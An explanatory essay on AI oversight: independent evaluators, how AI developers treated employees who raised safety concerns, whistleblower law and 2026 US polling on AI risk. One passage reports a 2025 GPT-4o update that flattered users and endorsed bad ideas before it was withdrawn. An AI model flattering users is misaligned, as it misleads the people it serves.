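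METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring exposed serious gaps, and OpenAI changed its practice, which is evidence that such ties don't always produce flattery. But METR had access only because OpenAI granted it, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, cannot deal with this pressure. The rules also don't cover recent employment at the company being evaluated or pending job offers from it.

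Anthropic's policy is more specific than the accord. Its outside reviewers need approval from a trust meant to represent the public's interest, and they can publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. A review is required only for models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, though the trust can ask for one sooner.

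Even a well-paid and independent auditor might not know what to measure. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people, for instance if a favourable report covers only the dangers that are easy to test. An auditor who finds something serious will report it to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to delay a release in the meantime.

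## How AI developers have treated people who raised concerns

An auditor who reports to a company's own board can protect the public only if the company responds well to bad news. Employees and outside critics have brought AI developers bad news for years, and the companies have responded with dismissals, legal demands, apologies and, in 2026, open agreement.

A single case can prove that a company did something, but not how often. Complaints that a manager listens to and resolves rarely reach a newspaper, so the published cases lean towards conflict. People who resign in public are also unusual. If ten out of 5,000 employees leave with a warning, perhaps only those ten were worried, or perhaps 1,000 were and the other 990 kept quiet. Employees who stay and say nothing may be content, afraid for their jobs or waiting for their shares to vest.

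### Gebru's paper at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with Emily Bender and others about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They argued that the models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from unchecked text, and write fluently enough to mislead people about how much the models understand.

Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues, criticising the company's diversity efforts. Google replied on December 2 that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her email to colleagues fell short of what it expected from a manager.

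Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had submitted it for review one day before the deadline rather than two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review.

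Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A manager told one group to "take great care to strike a positive tone". This is better evidence of downplaying than the argument over Gebru's resignation, because it shows Google made similar requests of other researchers.

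More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts it had caused, and Google later promised new procedures for handling such departures and for reviewing research. But in February 2021 it fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of copying confidential files. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper came out in March and listed Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

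### The attempt to remove Altman

In 2017, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, hired the lawyer Page Hedley to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race, but told *The New Yorker*, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept coming back to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of events nine years earlier.

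By 2023 some of OpenAI's directors were worried too, and they had the formal power to act. On November 17, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

After OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his removal put that deal in doubt, so their support for him is poor evidence that the directors were wrong.

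The directors' reasons came out slowly. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported an example from late 2022, when Altman told directors that an internal safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

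Toner had also co-written a paper on costly signals in AI a month before the firing. It praised Anthropic for delaying a chatbot and criticised OpenAI for setting off a race by releasing ChatGPT. Altman complained to her that the paper hurt the company, and she says he then misled other directors to push her off the board.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to fire Altman and then changed his mind. In October 2025, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also admitted that much of his evidence came second-hand from one other executive, Mira Murati.

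OpenAI disputes that its board fired Sam Altman over safety. WilmerHale, a law firm the board hired, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because a director who thinks a product is safe may still refuse to work with a chief executive who misreports which safety checks it has passed.

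Altman rejoined the board that month, and in May OpenAI set up a safety committee that at first included him. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another ousted director, wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Their experience supports this claim, since they lost their authority less than a week after OpenAI's staff and largest investor opposed them. They might have kept more support if they had published their evidence at the start.

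### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in spring 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control superintelligent systems, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of the others said little. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that May that this was because OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company or even mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

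Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign the agreement, although this could have cost him $2 million, according to Alexander. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed. *Vox* then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Nobody disputes that the agreements existed, but Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause, because executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely.

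Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It released them from their promise of silence unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Before these changes, silence or even praise from a former employee with $2 million at stake provided almost no evidence about OpenAI's safety.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 after questions on the forum LessWrong, and said that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

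### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

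- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk;
- let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and said that it already had an anonymous hotline. That October, it published its policy on raising concerns. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2025 OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, and it had done so only after the press exposed its exit agreements.

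The last request was the hardest for any company to grant, because it would let employees decide when to make confidential information public. A disgruntled or mistaken employee could do real damage, such as by revealing how to get around a safeguard. But without such a right, a company that ignores internal complaints can also keep them private.

### An economist leaves OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI until September 2025, raised concerns about its research on jobs. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message that their team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. According to *Wired*'s unnamed sources, OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on economic harm such as job losses, and this had contributed to at least two departures.

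After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions and not just publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the economics team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits.

*Wired* quoted both internal messages, but nobody has produced a study that OpenAI suppressed. In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI also published research comparing its models with professionals in 44 occupations, which is some evidence that it was not hiding a threat to jobs. But that research also advertised what the models could do, unlike a study of workers who had lost their jobs. OpenAI came under less pressure to change than it had over its exit agreements, because outsiders had no document to check.

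### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon came close to directly accusing AI executives of downplaying risk. In the posts announcing his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he wrote that executives choose measured words for journalists but "express fear privately", as paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob*. In the terms used earlier, he alleged a gap between *b*, what they believe, and *s*, what they tell the public. By contrast, Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, which would be a failure of judgement rather than candour.

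Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered questions from the Associated Press. Anthropic then gave CBS a statement about the strength of its safeguards. On September 13, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The same day, in an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. This is a remarkable statement from the head of an AI company, although Anthropic's reputation as the most candid company in the industry makes it easier for him to say.

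In an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually lead it to skip steps. He was training models, not testing their safety. His account is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had already cut corners, though it is good evidence of what people around him feared.

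Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which probably cost him millions of dollars. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he also had a financial reason not to criticise his former employer. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which critics took as a sign of coordination. He had clearly planned the publicity, but anyone who wanted people to hear the warning would have done the same.

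Some sceptics suspected a stunt to promote Anthropic's share offering. State of AI argues in *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) that no bank preparing to sell Anthropic's shares would want the company's head of alignment science to announce that there was no plan. Evan Hubinger had done so the day after Coxon resigned. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that Coxon was correct, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that the risk from current models was low, which most headlines left out.

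Hubinger is a better source than Coxon on some points, because he led the work he was describing and was risking his position by criticising it. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, long service and valuable shares have not made Anthropic's staff complacent overall. But the senior people may have been more worried when they joined.

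At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two safety employees said that developers should slow down. According to paddo, Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept their opinions private speak up once they see that others share them. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, which means that many more people were worried than had resigned.

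Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei said slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He may have been working on his proposal before Coxon posted. The proposal asked for less than Coxon did. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

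Politicians in both parties reacted within two days. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and that Republican Ted Cruz, who strongly supports winning the race with China, said guardrails were needed.

### Robinson's resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, he announced that he had resigned and argued that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". He wanted them to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do.

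An OpenAI safety employee who resigned objected mainly to learning from mistakes after release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI's argument for the method is reasonable, since real users find problems that testers miss, but the method works only while the company and everyone else can survive the failures.

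OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. It had itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that Robinson used as an example, but the two sides disagree about whether new safeguards are enough. Robinson told NPR that the company's "culture is broken", in an interview announced in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Outsiders can check whether a company has adopted a rule more easily than whether its managers welcome bad news. OpenAI began monitoring more of its training runs that month, but METR's findings explain that change better than Robinson's resignation does.

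Two days before Robinson's essay, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and "the trust essential to our work". OpenAI did not disclose what they had shared or with whom. There is no reported connection with Robinson's departure.

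These dismissals resemble earlier ones. Google had accused Mitchell of mishandling files, and in April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent its directors a memo warning that foreign spies could steal its secrets. OpenAI said he had leaked information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with three outside researchers. He also said the memo was a major reason for his firing, which OpenAI denies. AI companies have dangerous secrets to protect, but people who cannot see the information cannot tell whether a company fired someone for leaking it or for raising concerns.

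### Whether worried employees should leave

In an open letter published in the newsletter Transformer on October 8, Bengio (2026) urged employees who prioritise safety to leave frontier developers. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the AI race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". A safety team can make a model safer and also speed up the race by fixing a fault that would have delayed the launch.

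Bengio gave his own career as an example of motivated reasoning. For years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Few people in this debate admit to having been biased, and his admission supports the findings of the experiments in which people took on beliefs that suited their roles. He also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and the letter invites people to join such efforts. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

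Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He also argued that competition pushes every developer to spend too little on safety, and that companies that agreed to hold back together might be breaking antitrust law. He thought a researcher inside one company could do little about either problem.

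But Benton's point about secrecy is also a reason for some people to stay, because only insiders would notice a loss of control that the company had hidden. Bengio accepts that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Benton reports another common argument, that less conscientious people would replace those who left. Suppose that 100 of a company's 400 researchers are very worried. If 60 of them leave and people who aren't worried replace them, the worried share falls from 25% to 10%, and managers hear far fewer objections before a launch.

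Staying helps only if worried employees use their position. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and just got on with their work. An employee who thinks this way may do careful work but never slow a launch. Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows what an employee can achieve by speaking out, because a former employee could not have revealed as convincingly that Anthropic's current alignment lead saw no clear plan. Bengio's advice seems strongest for researchers who mainly make models more capable, and weakest for people who have the authority to delay a release or are willing to contradict their employer.

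### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, several nonprofits argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would weaken its charity's control over the company. Some of them were also campaigning for California's SB 53. OpenAI served subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence, on at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the youth-led group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home while he and his wife were having dinner and delivered a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the small watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had talked to about its restructuring. Both denied that Elon Musk funded them.

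OpenAI said its reason was Musk, who was suing the company over the same restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Kwon said that this raised fair questions about who was funding OpenAI's critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owns a competing developer.

Companies routinely ask for this kind of evidence, and questions about Musk's money were reasonable in a case he had brought. The request about SB 53 is harder to justify, because a bill on safety reporting had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Any company would know that answering such demands uses up a small charity's money and staff time, even if it had no wish to intimidate anyone.

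OpenAI did not withdraw its explanation, but Joshua Achiam, who led its work on mission alignment, criticised the company. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying that "this doesn't seem great". Calvin says that he objected to the demand for his documents and that OpenAI did not pursue it. He went public in October, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53.

### When companies changed course

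OpenAI has also given way to critics. In May 2025 it dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees and Hinton had publicly asked the attorneys general, who could have blocked the plan, to step in. The reversal is therefore better evidence that OpenAI responds to critics with legal power behind them than that it welcomes criticism.

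On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it flattered them and endorsed terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within about three days. The company then disclosed that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before launch, but that it had released the update anyway because test users liked it. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future launches.

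In this case OpenAI gave users' approval, a commercial signal, more weight than a safety concern, and the public knows this because the company admitted it. OpenAI could be frank because users had already seen the fault and it was easy to fix. Admitting that it had overruled testers about a danger nobody outside the company had noticed would have been harder.

### What the law protects

The "Right to Warn" letter called for protecting people who warn about dangers that might be legal. Legislators have since provided part of that protection.

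| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
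| US securities law | Employees of listed companies | Fraud against shareholders or breaches of securities rules | Supervisors, federal agencies or Congress |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, regulators or Congress |

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees for protected reports or using contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

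SB 53 would not have protected any of the public warnings of 2026. Coxon trained models, so he probably fell outside its definition of a covered employee, and both he and Hubinger addressed the public rather than an official. If the three dismissed researchers did give information to an outside safety organisation, that organisation was not a permitted recipient either. The act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It would therefore not protect an economist who thought his employer was hiding research on job losses.

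European law protects more kinds of people and sometimes allows them to go to the press. They can do so if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. The worker must be reporting a breach of the law, but hiding a serious danger could itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Someone in San Francisco may still find it hard to use a European court against an American employer.

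US securities law also bars listed companies from punishing employees who report that they reasonably believe the company misled investors about a danger. Anyone whose information leads the Securities and Exchange Commission to collect more than $1 million in penalties can claim 10% to 30% of the money. This gives employees a financial reason to expose understated risks, but only those that matter to shareholders.

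The federal bill comes closest to what the letter's signatories asked for. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law, and employees could not sign those protections away. Someone who lost their job for reporting such a danger could get it back, with double the lost pay. The bill would not protect employees who take their concerns straight to the public, as Coxon and Hubinger did. Congress has not passed the bill, and if it doesn't do so before January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

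## What the public thinks of AI companies and their warnings

Coxon and Hubinger made their concerns public, and at least six national polls on AI appeared in the United States in the six weeks after Coxon resigned. Most Americans said they were worried about AI, wanted outsiders to check the companies' work and did not trust the people in charge. Pollsters rarely ask whether AI companies hide the danger or exaggerate it, so public opinion on that question is less clear.

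### The polls of September and October 2026

*Politico* commissioned the earliest of these polls. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw very little risk or none. When asked what should happen next, 48% chose to pause because AI is already "good enough", and 31% chose to continue because of the benefits.

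Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online for Reuters over the four days to September 20. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent the technology from causing serious harm to society. Of all the autumn questions, this one came closest to measuring how people judge the companies' conduct, although someone who thought the companies were honest could still say they had done too little. The poll also found that 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development, so most knew something about the warnings.

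The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 30 found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. The poll also found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That figure is more convincing than most of its kind because the question mentioned a drawback.

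Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that more people wanted to slow development than stop it. Most Americans therefore wanted roughly what Altman and Amodei were then asking for, although they did not trust AI executives.

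The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans how fast AI is moving, without mentioning safety. 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

Opinion moved the other way in one poll. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), conducted from October 1 to 5, found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Warnings might produce this kind of change if they advertise a product's power, but this is one month's movement in one poll, and many other things happened in September.

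Support for outside checks was already high before the September alarm. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It found that 89% wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted independent evaluators to review those systems before release. These questions had no neutral or "don't know" option, which pushes support up. Support for independent review hardly differed by party, at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

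### Whether people think the companies mean what they say

In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% said these leaders were marketing their products as more powerful or important than they are. The question treats belief and marketing as alternatives, although an executive could believe the warning and also use it to sell products. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that only a minority of Americans take the cynical view of the warnings.

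It also shows that trust and belief in someone's sincerity are different things. If about 50% think the leaders believe their own warnings and 74% have little or no trust in them, the two groups must overlap by at least

50% + 74% − 100% = 24%

of adults. The two figures come from different samples about two weeks apart, so this is only a rough minimum. But it means that perhaps a quarter of Americans, and possibly many more, think AI leaders are honestly afraid and still don't trust them. That is a coherent position, since someone who believes a technology could kill everyone and goes on building it may be sincere and reckless. The same figures limit how much of the distrust could come from suspicion of hype. Even if everyone in the 26% distrusts the leaders, another 48% of adults distrust them for some other reason.

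People judge the companies' policy proposals much more harshly. In June, Verasight told respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry and asked which of four statements best matched the respondents' view.

| Answer | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to protect the public, because the companies are genuinely trying to prevent harm | 9% | 10% | 8% |
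| Mainly to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition | 43% | 53% | 39% |
| Public interest and self-interest equally | 15% | 12% | 14% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% | 24% | 38% |

Verasight's summary of the survey stressed the 9%. That figure is accurate, but another 15% thought the public interest counted for as much as self-interest, and a third had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 64% thought the proposals self-serving. Young adults were 14 points more cynical than pensioners, partly because more of them had an opinion. Without the undecided, the gap is about 7 points.

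The wording is also a problem, because the second answer combines a motive (benefiting the company) with a method (blocking competition). Someone like Mowshowitz, who objects that a company's proposed law is too weak and would displace stronger ones, has no answer that quite fits. In the questionnaire, this question comes right after others about biological weapons, cyberattacks and machines that nobody can shut down, which may have made people more suspicious. It also doesn't name any specific proposal, so most people were probably judging the companies in general.

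None of this would close the gap between the two figures. Americans seem far more willing to believe that AI executives are frightened (about half) than that the rules they propose are meant to benefit the public (9%). The polls were three months apart and offered very different answer options, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. The two beliefs are compatible, because an executive can believe in the danger and still favour a law that suits the company.

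Between May 13 and 15, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI, and offered a range of possible reasons. The survey had a margin of error of 2.7 points. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that big majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they also wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks simpler.

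More than half of respondents to the CBS poll accepted each motive, so some must have accepted both. This suggests that many Americans think AI companies have both selfish and generous motives. When Verasight made respondents choose a single answer about the companies' regulatory proposals, only 15% said both motives were involved. How cynical the public appears therefore depends partly on whether respondents can give more than one answer. The subjects also differed, since CBS asked about selling AI, where people expect a company to seek some benefit for itself.

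No major American poll of 2026 seems to have included a question on whether AI companies understate the danger, overstate it or describe it accurately. The *Politico* question covers only exaggeration for one motive. In November YouGov asked, in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), about executives' overall character, not what they say about risk. Someone who thinks the leaders are hiding a catastrophe and someone who thinks they made it up could both tell Quinnipiac they have no trust in the leaders at all. A pollster could distinguish these views with one extra question, preferably asked separately about extinction, jobs and harm to users, because someone might easily think that companies exaggerate the first and play down the other two.

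### Whose word people would take

The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety, and one in five trusted nobody. The rest tended to name AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. The institute is itself a nonprofit, so the result suits it. But AI companies still ranked fourth on a related question about who should decide how AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

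In June, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the safety of a new model, Verasight asked Americans which of the two they trusted more to judge it. The results were 30% for the government and 14% for Anthropic, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. Verasight's summary said that Americans trust the government twice as much, but that ratio comes only from the 44% who chose a side. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, though they may have been siding with President Trump's administration more than judging who was competent to test a model.

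Respondents gave a firmer answer when asked more generally who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, with 49% choosing the government and 15% the companies. The wording slightly favoured the companies, because the option giving them the final say included a reason, that they understand the technology better than regulators do. Democrats and Republicans chose the government at almost the same rate (53% and 52%).

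Admiration for a company seems to do little to change this. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, Slingshot Strategies collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April 2026, soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. People in both parties praised Anthropic for refusing to help with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and some treated the blacklisting as proof of its good character. A 27-year-old man in Ohio said "Anthropic should get a medal." People gave the company credit for a refusal that had plainly hurt it, which is how a costly signal should work. But these were people with strong feelings about the case. In Verasight's June poll, only about half of adults had heard of Anthropic's model, Claude.

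Warning of catastrophe doesn't reliably earn AI executives trust. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a CNBC poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg to act responsibly on AI and 69% did not trust Sam Altman. Their results were similar even though Altman has warned of extinction for a decade and Zuckerberg has called such fears hysterical. The most trusted of the nine executives, at 35%, was Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried". Nadella is also less famous and appears less often in the courts or the gossip columns, which may explain his score better than his statements about risk do.

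Experiments can isolate the effect of the messenger better than polls. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could soon build a nuclear submarine, and varied the supposed author. About 23% of the students moved towards the article's conclusion when it came from a source they trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and about 7% when it came from one they didn't, such as *Pravda*. A month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument and forgot where they had read it. If AI warnings work the same way, an executive's poor reputation may matter less a few weeks after the warning than on the day.

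Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that a distrusted speaker can be persuasive when arguing against his own interest. A convicted criminal had almost no influence when he argued that courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. An AI executive who calls AI dangerous should benefit from the same effect, but only with people who think the warning is bad for business. The 26% who see such warnings as marketing think they serve the executive's own interest, so the effect should not apply to them.

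Verasight also ran a small experiment on whether the messenger affects support, though it tested a policy rather than a warning. It described a bill that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 850. The difference was larger among Republicans, with 48% support with his name and 59% without it. A pollster could test warnings the same way, by showing respondents the same paragraph about the danger and attributing it to Altman for some, and to a university researcher or an employee who has just resigned for others.

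### How much the wording matters

The share of Americans who worry about extinction ranges from almost three quarters to less than a tenth, depending on what the pollster asks. The lowest figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between May 29 and June 3 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Answer | Share |
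|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| *Politico*, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| *The Argument*, May–June | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| *Politico*, September | "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% |
| *The Argument*, May–June | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% |

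Most of the spread is probably due to the questions, though some reflects real changes between June and September and differences between registered voters and adults in general. It is easy to say that you are "somewhat concerned" about a danger someone has just described to you, and it would be odd to say that human survival doesn't concern you.

In *The Argument*'s poll, 25% of voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not put it among their top two issues. Jain takes this to mean that hardly anyone is very worried. People may instead feel unable to do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator* and said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which polls that prompt people about extinction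 would miss.

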